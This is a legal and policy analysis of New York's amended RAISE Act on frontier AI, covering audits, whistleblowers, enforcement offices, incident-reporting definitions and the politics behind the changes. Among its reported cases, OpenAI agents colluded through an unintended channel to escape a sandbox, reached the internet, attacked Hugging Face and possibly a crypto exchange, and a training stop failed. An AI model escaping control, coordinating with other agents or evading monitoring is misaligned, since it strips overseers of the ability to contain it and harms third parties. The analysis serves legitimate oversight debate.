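The March 2025 bill relied on independent auditors to find problems that the state would miss. The New York State Senate's text of the bill required every large developer to hire one each year to check whether it was complying with the law. The auditor could see unredacted material, and its report had to list any violations it found and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had enough authority to do the job. The developer had to publish a redacted copy of the report and show the attorney general the full version on request.

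These audits would have had weaknesses. The developer would have chosen and paid the auditor, and the bill neither set up an accreditation system nor defined independence. It required only that audits follow "best practices", although few settled practices existed for auditing frontier AI. Still, the attorney general would have received a yearly document naming specific failures, written by someone who had seen the evidence. Under the amended Act, she has to find those failures another way.

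The same bill protected employees who warned the developer or the attorney general about an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm. The protection applied even if the developer was not breaking the law, so an engineer could have reported a dangerous gap in a lawful safety plan. "Employee" included contractors, corporate officers and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. An employee who suffered retaliation could ask a court for a temporary order while the case continued.

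The sponsors removed the provisions on retaliation and audits before the vote, and the chapter amendment did not restore them, but some lawyers still describe them as part of the law. The law firm Jones Walker writes that the statute prohibits retaliation against employees who disclose such risks. *From Transparency to Oversight*, a summary by the law firm Kilpatrick, lists audits among developers' obligations.

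Employees do have some protection under New York's Labor Law, which forbids retaliation against workers who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An employee who reveals that a developer is ignoring its framework would have a good claim to that protection, because ignoring the framework breaks the RAISE Act. An unpaid adviser, or a researcher worried about a more speculative danger, might not. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the attorney general's office publicized a portal where technology workers can report dangerous and possibly illegal AI development. The portal could partly replace the audits as a source of evidence, but only if someone inside a company uses it.

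### The bill to bring audits back

Assembly bill A11636 would restore a form of outside checking. Under the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), every large frontier developer would have to hire a "third party verifier" each year to report on whether it had followed its framework. The verifier would also assess:

- where the framework is too vague for anyone to judge compliance;
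- whether the developer's redactions are justified;
- whether the developer's statements to the public or the state are inconsistent with what the verifier found.

The check on redactions would address the problem of the blacked-out threshold. Under this bill, DIGIT and the attorney general could not demand the framework itself, but the verifier would see it. Both offices could read the verifier's unredacted report on request, and the public would get a summary within 60 days after the report is completed. The attorney general could seek the usual penalties from a developer that didn't comply.

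The drafters also tried to make the verifiers more independent than the auditors of 2025. A developer could not make payment depend on the result, and neither side could have a financial stake in the other. Developers could choose their own verifiers through 2028, but from 1 January 2029 they would have to choose one that DIGIT had accredited. DIGIT could bar a verifier's employees from working for a frontier developer for some time after they leave. Developers would still pay their verifiers and choose among the accredited firms, so some of the old conflict of interest would remain.

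The bill seems very unlikely to pass this term. The Assembly's Rules Committee introduced it on 29 July 2026 at the request of a member named Wright, and the Assembly sent it to its Committee on Science and Technology. No later action is known. New York bills lapse at the end of each two-year legislative term, and the current term ends with 2026. Unless both houses pass the bill in December, supporters will have to reintroduce it in 2027.

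California may have independent safety audits for AI models before New York does. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up a new system for them, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

### Who is doing the work so far

On 21 September 2026, a little over three months before the Act takes effect, Hochul named Marc Gilman deputy director of DIGIT to oversee the law's rollout. He is the office's first full-time employee. According to Spangler, Gilman is a technology lawyer who previously led compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company in California, and teaches compliance at Fordham Law. His background suits an office that will initially spend much of its time on forms and deadlines, but the office will also need people who can judge whether a risk assessment is technically sound.

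DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, which gave developers 52 days to register. The state does not seem to have published DIGIT's budget or total staff. Without those figures, it is hard to know whether DIGIT could study a complicated incident report or only check that it was complete.

On the same day, Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY). The center will test powerful AI systems with computing from Empire AI, the state's research consortium, according to News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026). CBS News reports in *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) that the center's researchers will study whether systems are safe and secure, whether people can manipulate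 them and whether they can produce dangerous results. In January, SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation’s First Independent AI Research Center* (2026) announced the money for the center: a $30 million gift from a group of donors and $25 million from the state.

The center might supply some of the expertise that DIGIT lacks, but the amended Act gives it no role. The center can test models already on the market, but it would need the developer's permission to test an unreleased one. A Chinese-language news report by 張 (2026), *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*, describes the center as working with DIGIT to review the frameworks that companies submit. Developers must publish their frameworks but don't have to submit them to DIGIT. The report may be using "submit" loosely, or the state may be planning a rule that would require submission.

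On 17 November, Attorney General James announced her own team, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. Cristy Phillips, formerly a special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will run it. EconoTimes reported that the unit was still hiring about six weeks before the Act was due to take effect.

According to StateScoop, ASSET is also responsible for consumer privacy, cybersecurity, digital scams and online safety, along with laws on how chatbots respond to suicidal users, on chatbot features for children and on intimate images made with AI. The unit will also draft policy and give technical help to investigators elsewhere in the office. RAISE Act cases may have to compete for its time, because a missing paragraph in a safety framework usually doesn't produce the identifiable victims and regular complaints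 that harmful chatbots and fake images do. But a permanent team with technical staff is much more likely to notice such an omission than a general consumer-protection office.

### Is a financial regulator a good choice?

The law firm Alston & Bird describes the amended Act as a significant expansion of DFS's authority, which now covers large AI developers that have nothing to do with finance. But DFS already had relevant systems and experience that a new agency would have had to build. It registers companies, charges them for the cost of supervising them and keeps their confidential information private. Since 2017 it has required the financial firms it regulates to report serious cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, the same period that the RAISE Act normally allows. It also took on an unfamiliar technology in 2015, when it began licensing virtual currency businesses.

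Financial regulators also have established ways to share confidential information across state lines. Narayan (2026) argues in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could use an existing financial-regulatory platform to exchange confidential AI safety reports. Narayan is particularly concerned about models that developers use internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public products. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI agents that mostly ran on an unreleased model found an unintended way to communicate and worked together to get onto the internet. The public has few independent ways to learn about such models, so a secure channel between regulators could be valuable.

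The first argument against DFS is that its staff know about bank capital, insurance contracts and money laundering, while the amended Act deals with biological weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and models that escape their developers' control. The Homeland Security division plans for mass-casualty emergencies and might see sooner what an incident report meant for the public, though it isn't an AI laboratory either. DIGIT can forward reports to the division but doesn't have to. The Act partly covers the most urgent cases by requiring a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

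The governor appoints the DFS superintendent, while voters elect the attorney general, who would have received every incident report under the June 2025 bill. Under the amended Act, a governor who wanted to avoid a fight with the AI industry could appoint a superintendent who made few referrals. A future attorney general might be equally reluctant to sue, and under the June 2025 bill no other agency could have imposed a penalty. Under the amended Act, DIGIT can at least penalize a developer that refuses to register.

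A more serious difficulty is that DIGIT lacks the powers that give DFS much of its strength as a regulator. Banks cooperate with DFS because it can examine their records and revoke their licenses, and AI developers will know that DIGIT can do neither. DFS's experience in handling registrations and confidential reports will help immediately, but its supervisory experience will be of limited use unless DIGIT's rules or a new law give DIGIT more to examine.

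## What must developers report, and which failures can be punished?

DIGIT has no power to inspect developers, so it will learn about them mostly from what they publish or report. The amended Act requires large frontier developers to follow a published framework, issue a report with each new model, tell the truth about catastrophic risk, report critical safety incidents, and send DIGIT summaries of the risks from internal use. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty from a large developer that violates any of these duties. Smaller frontier developers owe some of the same duties, but the Act sets no penalty for them.

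Incident reports will probably be rare, because most kinds of incident count only if someone dies or is hurt. In September 2026 an OpenAI research model got onto the internet without permission. Based on the public facts, the amended Act would probably not have required a report of this, though the June 2025 bill probably would have.

### Who owes each duty

The table follows the New York State Senate's text of the amended Act. "Court penalty" means the civil penalty the attorney general can seek in a lawsuit.

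| Duty | Who owes it | Who receives the information | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a framework | Large frontier developers | The public | Court penalty |
| Publish a material change to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days | Large frontier developers | The public | Court penalty |
| Publish a transparency report when releasing a model | All frontier developers | The public | Court penalty, for large developers only |
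| Add summaries of risk assessments to that report | Large frontier developers | The public | Court penalty |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management | All frontier developers | Any audience | Court penalty, for large developers only |
| Make no such statement about following the framework | Large frontier developers | Any audience | Court penalty |
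| Report a critical safety incident within 72 hours | All frontier developers | DIGIT | Court penalty, for large developers only |
| Disclose an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | A suitable authority, such as the police | Court penalty, for large developers only |
| Send summaries of internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months | Large frontier developers | DIGIT | Court penalty |
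| Register and keep the registration current | Large frontier developers | DIGIT | $1,000 a day from DIGIT, and possibly a court penalty |
| Review the framework every year | Large frontier developers | No one | None listed |
| Keep the original text of redacted passages for five years | All frontier developers | No one | None listed |

Two duties, the annual review and the retention of redacted text, have no penalty because section 1427, the penalty clause, lists particular failures instead of covering every breach of the Act. The attorney general could still act on a missed review if the developer promised one in its framework, which it probably would, since the framework must explain how the developer will update it. Penalizing a developer for destroying redacted text would be harder, unless the loss made one of its published documents non-compliant.

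### The smaller developers

Section 1427 names only large frontier developers. Suppose a new laboratory raises $3 billion, trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and earns $50 million in a year. If the laboratory loses control of the model and someone is injured, it must tell DIGIT within 72 hours. If it hides the incident, it breaks the law, but the attorney general cannot seek the court penalty. DIGIT cannot impose its daily penalty either, because a laboratory of this size does not have to register. DIGIT might not know the laboratory had trained a frontier model.

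A fast-growing company can stay in this position for some time, because the $500 million threshold applies to the previous calendar year's revenue. A developer that earned $100 million in 2027 and $2 billion in 2028 would face no court penalty for anything it did before 1 January 2029.

The June 2025 bill would have let the attorney general seek a penalty for any breach by any developer it covered, including laboratories that spend heavily but have little revenue.

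The duties that carry no penalty may still have some effect. Most companies try to obey the law, and investors or customers may ask whether a laboratory complies. The Act also preserves remedies under other laws, so the attorney general could try to use a more general statute. But a small laboratory would have a reason not to report an embarrassing incident, and the Act does little to counter that.

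### Breaking the developer's own framework

A large frontier developer violates the Act if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and the clause has no exception for small or honest mistakes. If a developer promises in its framework to give outside evaluators 20 working days with each model but gives them 18, it has violated the Act. A court would presumably set a tiny penalty, because the amount depends on severity.

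This gives developers a reason to promise less. A developer could easily break a promise to give outside evaluators 20 working days, but it would be almost impossible to break a promise to consult them where the developer judges it useful. The Act discourages vagueness by requiring the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, so the attorney general could argue that a vague framework does not comply. But the required detail is about what the developer does, so a detailed account of a weak procedure would probably satisfy the Act.

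Developers can also change their promises. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they came near certain danger thresholds (cited in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, 2026).

The 30-day period for publishing changes makes this easier. A developer could drop a commitment on 1 March, release a model that would have broken it on 2 March, and publish the new framework on 30 March. The developer would say it followed the framework in effect on the day of release. The attorney general would answer that the Act requires a developer to comply with the framework it publishes, and that on 2 March the public could see only the old one. Her reading fits the purpose of the law better,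 but the text does not settle which reading is correct.

It is also uncertain which documents count as a developer's "frontier AI framework". OpenAI keeps a *Frontier Governance Framework* for legal compliance and a separate Preparedness Framework, which sets out the company's own approach to severe risks and sometimes goes beyond what the law requires. OpenAI could argue that only the legal document counts, so section 1427 would not apply to its more ambitious promises. However, the Act defines a framework as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Preparedness Framework seems to fit that description at least in part. The ban on false statements could also apply if a developer claimed to be following a voluntary policy that it was ignoring.

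### False statements

A frontier developer must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. The ban covers interviews, social media posts and testimony as well as formal documents. It does not apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

A chief executive might say, incorrectly, that a new model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. If careful tests had supported the claim, the exception would protect the company. If the chief executive sincerely believed the claim but had never asked to see any tests, the statement was perhaps made in good faith but was hardly reasonable. If staff had warned that the model failed the tests, the statement was neither reasonable nor made in good faith.

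The June 2025 bill covered false statements and omissions only if the developer made them knowingly, and only in or about the documents the bill required. The amended Act covers statements made anywhere and doesn't require knowledge, so the attorney general has less to prove. But the Act no longer mentions omissions, so to punish one, the attorney general would have to show that the omission made the developer's statements misleading.

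### Reports at release, and the deployment ban they replaced

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The basic report need only give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. Developers can include this information in a *system card*, the technical document that many already publish with a model.

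Large developers partly control when they must issue a new report, because the framework must explain how they decide that a model has changed enough to need one. A company that sets a high threshold could release many small updates without a new report, even if the updates together made the model much more capable.

The June 2025 bill also regulated the decision to release a model. According to the New York State Senate's text, a large developer had to put "appropriate safeguards" in place before deploying a frontier model, and could not deploy one if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state could have acted before any harm occurred, and a court would have decided whether the risk was unreasonable, much as courts decide whether a driver or a doctor was careless.

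The change matters most when a developer finds a danger and releases the model anyway. Suppose tests show that a model gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and the developer releases it without extra protections because a competitor has just released something similar. The June 2025 bill would have let the state sue over the release itself, but under the amended Act the release is a violation only if the developer's framework ruled it out. If the framework allows such a release with a vice president's approval, the developer has complied as long as it got that approval and reported its test results truthfully.

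The amended Act helps the state when a developer breaks a specific promise. The attorney general can compare the promise with the conduct and does not need to prove that the risk was unreasonable, which would probably require a long dispute between expert witnesses. The June 2025 bill required developers to "implement" their safety protocols, which arguably meant following them, but the amended Act leaves no doubt that they must.

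The amended Act also drops the June 2025 bill's requirement that developers keep test records detailed enough for the tests to be repeated. Developers would have had to keep them for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. The attorney general could have obtained those records in a lawsuit. If she sues over a misleading test summary under the amended Act, the developer may no longer have the underlying results.

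### Internal use

AI laboratories often use their best models internally, to write software or do research, for months before any release. The June 2025 bill covered much of this use because it defined "deploy" to include using a model, except to train, develop or evaluate it or to comply with the law. A company that used an unreleased model to write its business software would have needed a safety protocol and been subject to the ban on unreasonably risky deployment. The amended Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so internal use alone does not trigger a transparency report.

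The framework must explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send DIGIT a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that DIGIT agrees to. The June 2025 bill did not require regular reports of this kind.

The word "any" may weaken the duty. A developer that made one assessment a year could argue that it had nothing to summarize in the other three quarters. The Act does not say how often developers must assess internal risk, so whether that argument worked would again depend on what the framework promised. The summaries also don't have to list near misses, although an honest assessment would usually discuss them.

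### The two definitions of an incident

The 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The earlier date should apply, though a developer might argue for the later one. Otherwise a company could extend the deadline by delaying its own conclusion, and the second test would serve no purpose. California's law allows 15 days. The first report needs only the date, a plain description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. The developer may correct or expand the report later.

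What counts as an incident matters more than the length of the deadline. New York took its four categories of incident from California's act, and an analysis by the California State Assembly lists them in nearly the same words. The next table compares them with the June 2025 bill's definition of "safety incident".

| Event | June 2025 bill | Amended Act |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale harm | Reportable if it amounts to critical harm | Reportable if it results from a catastrophic risk that has come about |
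| Theft or leak of model weights | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| A model acts on its own, or the developer loses control of it | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| A critical safeguard fails | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Not listed |
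| Someone uses a model without authorization | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Not listed |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Not listed separately | Reportable if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to elicit it |

Under the June 2025 bill, a developer would have had to report a near miss, such as a foreign intelligence service stealing a model's weights, once there was evidence that it increased the risk of critical harm. Under the amended Act, the developer must report such a theft only if it leads to a death or injury, by which time the report is much less useful. The amended Act is broader in one respect, because developers must report a loss of control that injures a single person even if it is not evidence of a larger danger.

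The narrow definition also weakens the 24-hour rule, because the duty to warn an authority applies only to critical safety incidents. Suppose a developer loses control of a model that is attacking a hospital's computers, and no patient has yet come to harm. Unless the model deceived the developer, the event may not meet the definition, in which case the Act would not require a warning. Most companies would surely call the police anyway, but the law should require them to warn an authority.

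### Applying both definitions to OpenAI's September incident

On 20 September 2026, OpenAI was testing a model on an information-search task in a *sandbox*, a computing environment closed off from the internet. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the model found a way to send queries to a public chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI disclosed the incident on Friday, 25 September, and paused training and testing of its most capable models.

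The RAISE Act's duties had not yet taken effect, but the case is a good test of the Act's definitions. No one is known to have died or been hurt, so only the deception category could apply under the amended Act. Whether it did would depend on several facts.

One question is whether the model deceived OpenAI. Going through a gap in a network filter is not obviously deceptive. It would look more deceptive if the model had disguised its queries, or if its reasoning showed that it knew OpenAI would object and tried to avoid notice. The quick alert suggests that the model did not hide well, but the Act does not require the deception to succeed.

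The test's purpose also matters, because the Act excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The exclusion probably would not apply to a test of searching for information, because such a test is not designed to see whether a model will deceive its developer. It would apply if OpenAI had designed the test to see whether the model would cheat to get past the controls.

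The state would also need evidence of a materially increased catastrophic risk. Asking a chatbot some questions is far less serious than causing 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's logs might contain evidence of something worse, such as that the model could have attacked another company by the same route. Kahn also reports that Transluce, an independent AI research firm, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. If the same model was responsible, the state's case would be much stronger.

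Finally, the Act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. OpenAI had not released this model, so the Act's coverage could depend on whether staff or computers in the state had helped to develop or run it. Developers could also cite the lack of a New York connection to contest other duties that concern unreleased models.

On the facts now public, the incident was probably not reportable under the amended Act, but it probably would have been under the June 2025 bill. The model did something no user had asked for, and two technical controls failed, the network filter and the automatic stop. OpenAI could have argued that a few chatbot queries were not "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. The state would have replied that a model had left its sandbox and stayed online for more than two hours after the alarm, so OpenAI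 was less able to contain a dangerous model than anyone had assumed. The state has the better argument.

If the incident was reportable, OpenAI may have known enough to start the 72-hour reporting period by 20 September, when its employee acknowledged the alert. The deadline would then have been 23 September, two days before the public disclosure. OpenAI could reply that it needed to study the logs before it could reasonably believe the event qualified.

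California has already faced a more serious case under almost the same definition. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 700 of the OpenAI agents that got onto the internet during the July 2026 cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California governor's emergency services office, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

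KQED explains that the law requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The second reason is open to dispute, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, while the exclusion covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. A New York court would not have to follow California's view, but developers will cite it.

OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen its law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). New York may be able to act without a new statute. DIGIT could try to use its rulemaking power to require reports of escapes and failed safeguards that hurt no one, though a developer might object that the legislature deliberately left such events out.

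DIGIT might also learn of a near miss up to three months later, from a summary of internal-use risk, if training and testing a model count as "internal use", which the Act does not define. If a developer promised in its framework that training would stop automatically after an alert, a failure like the one in September could breach the framework even if the incident was not reportable.

### How confidential the reports are

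Incident reports are exempt from the state's Freedom of Information Law, even after DIGIT passes them to another agency. The June 2025 bill had no special exemption, so requests for these reports would have fallen under the state's ordinary rules, which already protect trade secrets and some law enforcement records.

The exemption for internal-use summaries appears to contain a drafting error. It covers assessments reported under section 1421, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. A journalist could therefore argue that the exemption covers nothing. A court would probably correct the mistake, especially since another clause requires DIGIT to limit access to these reports to authorized staff.

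Incident reports are exempt from public requests, but they can still be disclosed in other ways. The developer may publish its own report. A person injured in an incident could sue the developer and ask for a copy, because the exemption covers only requests to the government. DIGIT might also be able to publish an incident report, since the Act says only that the public has no right to demand one. DIGIT's annual report, however, must keep incidents anonymous.

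Some confidentiality makes sense because a report may describe a weakness that the developer has not yet fixed, and a company will write more frankly if competitors cannot read it. But the people most affected by an incident may not be told about it. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the July attack itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. Even if such an attack were reportable in New York, the Act would not require the developer or DIGIT to tell the victim.

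### Reporting under a federal standard instead

DIGIT can let developers report incidents under a federal standard instead, if that standard is roughly as strict as New York's or stricter and is intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. The federal standard does not have to involve New York. A standard that gave developers 15 days to report would probably not qualify.

A developer that opts into the federal standard for incident reporting complies with New York's 72-hour and 24-hour rules to the extent that it meets that standard. The option covers only incident reporting, so the developer must still meet New York's requirements for its framework, transparency reports and internal-use summaries.

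A developer that chooses this option and then misses a federal requirement violates the RAISE Act, which could make voluntary federal guidance binding on that developer. The attorney general could probably seek a court penalty from a large developer for failing to report as section 1422 requires, although section 1427 does not mention federal standards. A smaller developer would again face no penalty.

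The arrangement could give New York more information than its own definition does. If a federal standard required reports of escapes or stolen weights before anyone was hurt, DIGIT would receive copies from every developer that had opted in. But DIGIT must designate a standard by regulation and is unlikely to have done so when the Act takes effect, so developers will probably have to report directly to New York at first.

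## Why were the terms changed, and was the result a softening?

Governor Hochul wanted New York's law to match California's, and AI companies had been asking for the same thing. In December 2025 she offered the legislature a text nearly identical to California's act, and over the next ten days the sponsors won back parts of their bill. The result is much softer than the bill both houses passed in June and somewhat tougher than the governor's draft. She said she rewrote the bill because it lacked specificity. That may explain why she removed the ban on risky releases, but it doesn't explain why she cut the fines.

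### The governor's draft

The bill reached Hochul on Tuesday, 9 December, and she sent a marked-up copy back to the legislature the same day. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported two days later that she had replaced the original text with California's. Bloomberg Government's *NY’s Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025), based on a copy of the draft, describes the changes similarly. The governor's office declined to discuss the details, so most of them come from unnamed people who had read the draft, some of whom clearly disliked it.

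*New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, Lapowsky's article for the AI news site Transformer, reports that the draft limited fines to $1 million, defined large developers by revenue, and dropped both the deployment ban and the clause on knowledge distillation. Dayen, writing in the progressive magazine *The American Prospect*, reported the same $1 million limit "for any violation" and a 15-day deadline for incident reports. Both accounts are consistent with a report that Hochul preferred a flat $1 million penalty. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine repeats that report in *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* without naming its source. Under a flat limit, the maximum fine would not have risen for a repeat violation.

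A person familiar with the talks told Axios that the draft also dropped the duty to report security incidents. Since the draft had a reporting deadline, this person probably meant incidents that had not yet hurt anyone, such as the theft of model weights. Lapowsky reports that developers would have had to disclose incidents only after harm had occurred.

The governor had the stronger bargaining position. Andrews explains in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the bill would have died if she had done nothing by the end of the year. MultiState writes that she reportedly threatened a veto if the legislature refused California's text, and one of Lapowsky's sources summed up her message as "Take it or leave it." But a veto would have been awkward to explain, because the Senate had passed the bill by 58 votes to 1 and her office kept saying that New York's approach should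 be a model for the nation.

### What the legislators won back

City & State New York (2025), in an article republished by Route Fifty, gives the fullest account of the final bargain. The sponsors restored the 72-hour reporting deadline. They also secured a requirement that developers report an incident when they reasonably believe it has occurred, whereas the draft required a report only once an incident had definitely occurred.

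The draft required developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they "approach" various risks. The final text requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" those risks. These small edits matter because a company can have an approach to a risk, such as biological weapons, without taking any specific steps to address it.

The sponsors' announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), also mentions the new office, the fees that pay for it and the $3 million maximum penalty for repeat violations.

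The legislators recovered very little on fines. The draft would have cut the maximum fine for a later violation from $30 million to $1 million, and they got it raised to $3 million. They won no increase for first violations. They also failed to save the deployment ban and the threshold based on computing costs.

Senator Gounardes still told City & State that New York had passed "the strongest law in the country", and Assemblymember Bores said the sponsors had proved that California's act was "not the ceiling on AI safety". Both had reason to present the deal favorably. A week earlier, according to Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*, Gounardes had described the choice as one between leading on AI safety and caving to "Big Tech and VC bullies".

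### The governor's explanation

Hochul explained her decision in approval memorandum 76, the number given in BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025). After complaining that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", she announced an agreement on "certain clarifications". As DWT quotes it, her account of the agreement has four parts:

- Developers will publish frameworks with standardized criteria.
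- They will report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- If an unaffiliated company has modified a model, the original developer may explain in its incident report what it doesn't know.
- A new office will receive the reports.

The changes replaced the entire law, so "clarifications" understates them. The account leaves out the two largest changes, the 90% cut in the maximum fines and the removal of the deployment ban. It also presents 72-hour reporting as new in the agreement, though the June 2025 bill already required it. The deadline was new only compared with the governor's own draft.

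The complaint about specificity is reasonable, because the June 2025 bill did not define terms such as "unreasonable risk" and "appropriate safeguards", while the amended Act lists the subjects that a framework must cover. But it does not explain the lower penalties, since a maximum of $1 million is no more specific than a maximum of $10 million. Berman and Oberfield report that Hochul pressed hard to reduce the penalties, so she must have had another reason, most likely that she wanted to match California.

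### Did the federal executive order matter?

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December. It directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatened states with the loss of federal broadband money. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later (Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, 2026, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*).

Hochul sent her draft two days before Trump's order, so the order can't have caused it, though the threat of one could have. Trump had announced the plan by Monday, 8 December, when the sponsors condemned it in a statement (New York State Senate, *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores*, 2025). Hochul told reporters the same day that it "would be devastating" if Washington stopped states from protecting their citizens.

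WRVO's *Gov. Kathy Hochul wants to soften New York’s AI bill* (2025), a public radio report, provides the best direct evidence that Trump's order influenced Hochul. It reports that she acknowledged the order was now part of her decision-making. But it quotes only remarks from 8 December, so she was apparently talking about an order that Trump had not yet signed. AI companies had also been recommending California's text to her before Trump's announcement, which gave her another reason to choose it.

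New York's terms became stricter after Trump signed the order, as the 72-hour deadline and the $3 million maximum both returned between 9 and 19 December. The order may have made matching California more attractive, because the White House mainly objected to a patchwork of conflicting state laws. But there is no sign that it changed any particular term, and Hochul used the federal government's inaction as an argument for signing. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) quotes her calling the law part of "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states".

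### Lobbying and campaign money

The most aggressive opponents were investors. Lapowsky reports that the American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York in 2025. Dayen reports that an allied group sent New Yorkers text messages against the bill. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also funded Leading the Future, which had $100 million in pledges. It is a super PAC, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums independently of candidates.

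Bores was running for Congress, and Leading the Future began advertising against him the week Hochul sent her draft. In one ad, the committee warned that the RAISE Act would create "a chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation." The primary was still many months away, so Lapowsky suggests that the committee may also have been trying to influence the governor. Bores called the campaign "a message to the governor". One person who had read the draft told Lapowsky that the committee had scared Hochul, but called this a "gut reaction".

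Both sides raised money for Hochul while the bill was pending. The investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, and the trade association Tech:NYC each held a fundraiser for her. Bores held one that brought in $250,000. Her spokesperson said that donations "have no impact on government decisions". No public evidence contradicts this, and because both sides raised money, the donations alone don't explain which side she chose.

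It is also unclear how much of the draft the local industry had requested. Lapowsky's sources said Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's, so the governor went further than the lobby wanted. In public, Tech:NYC's president, Julie Samuels, called California's law workable and said New York should copy it. Both accounts could be true, since an association can dislike parts of a law and still prefer it to a stricter one. Hochul may have chosen California's text partly because it was already law and acceptable to the companies, which was useful with ten days left to negotiate.

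The large laboratories welcomed the signed law. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company still preferred a federal standard but called the combination of New York and California "a big step in the right direction", according to Andrews. At the time, OpenAI's president was funding a committee that had attacked the earlier version. Anthropic supported the law in December, though its co-founder Jack Clark had criticized the bill in June for unclear definitions and for fines that could reach millions of dollars over minor, technical violations. Bores had replied that courts normally reserve maximum fines for severe violations.

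Some advocates of regulation were relieved, and others were disappointed. Parents organized by the Tech Oversight Project had asked Hochul to sign the bill with minimal changes. One of them, Mary Rodee, whose son died by suicide after an online extortion scam, asked why technology companies "get to fight safety protocols". Lobbyists for the Secure AI Project, which had worked for the bill, called the outcome "a historic win" for their client in their Monday Morning Memo. Lobbyists tend to describe their results this way, but the group could easily have ended the year with a veto or a copy of California's law.

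### Comparing the result with the June bill and with California

According to reports, the governor's draft matched California's act on fines, the reporting deadline and the revenue threshold, and like that act it had no deployment ban. The California column below therefore also shows roughly what she first proposed.

| Term | June 2025 bill | California's act | Amended Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine, first violation | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
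| Maximum fine, later violation | $30 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| Ban on releases that create an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Stolen model weights | Reportable if the theft shows an increased risk | Reportable only if someone dies or is hurt | Reportable only if someone dies or is hurt |
| Casualties that count as large-scale harm | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 |
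| Dedicated office with power to make rules | No | No | Yes |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | No | Yes | No |
| Start date | 90 days after signing | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

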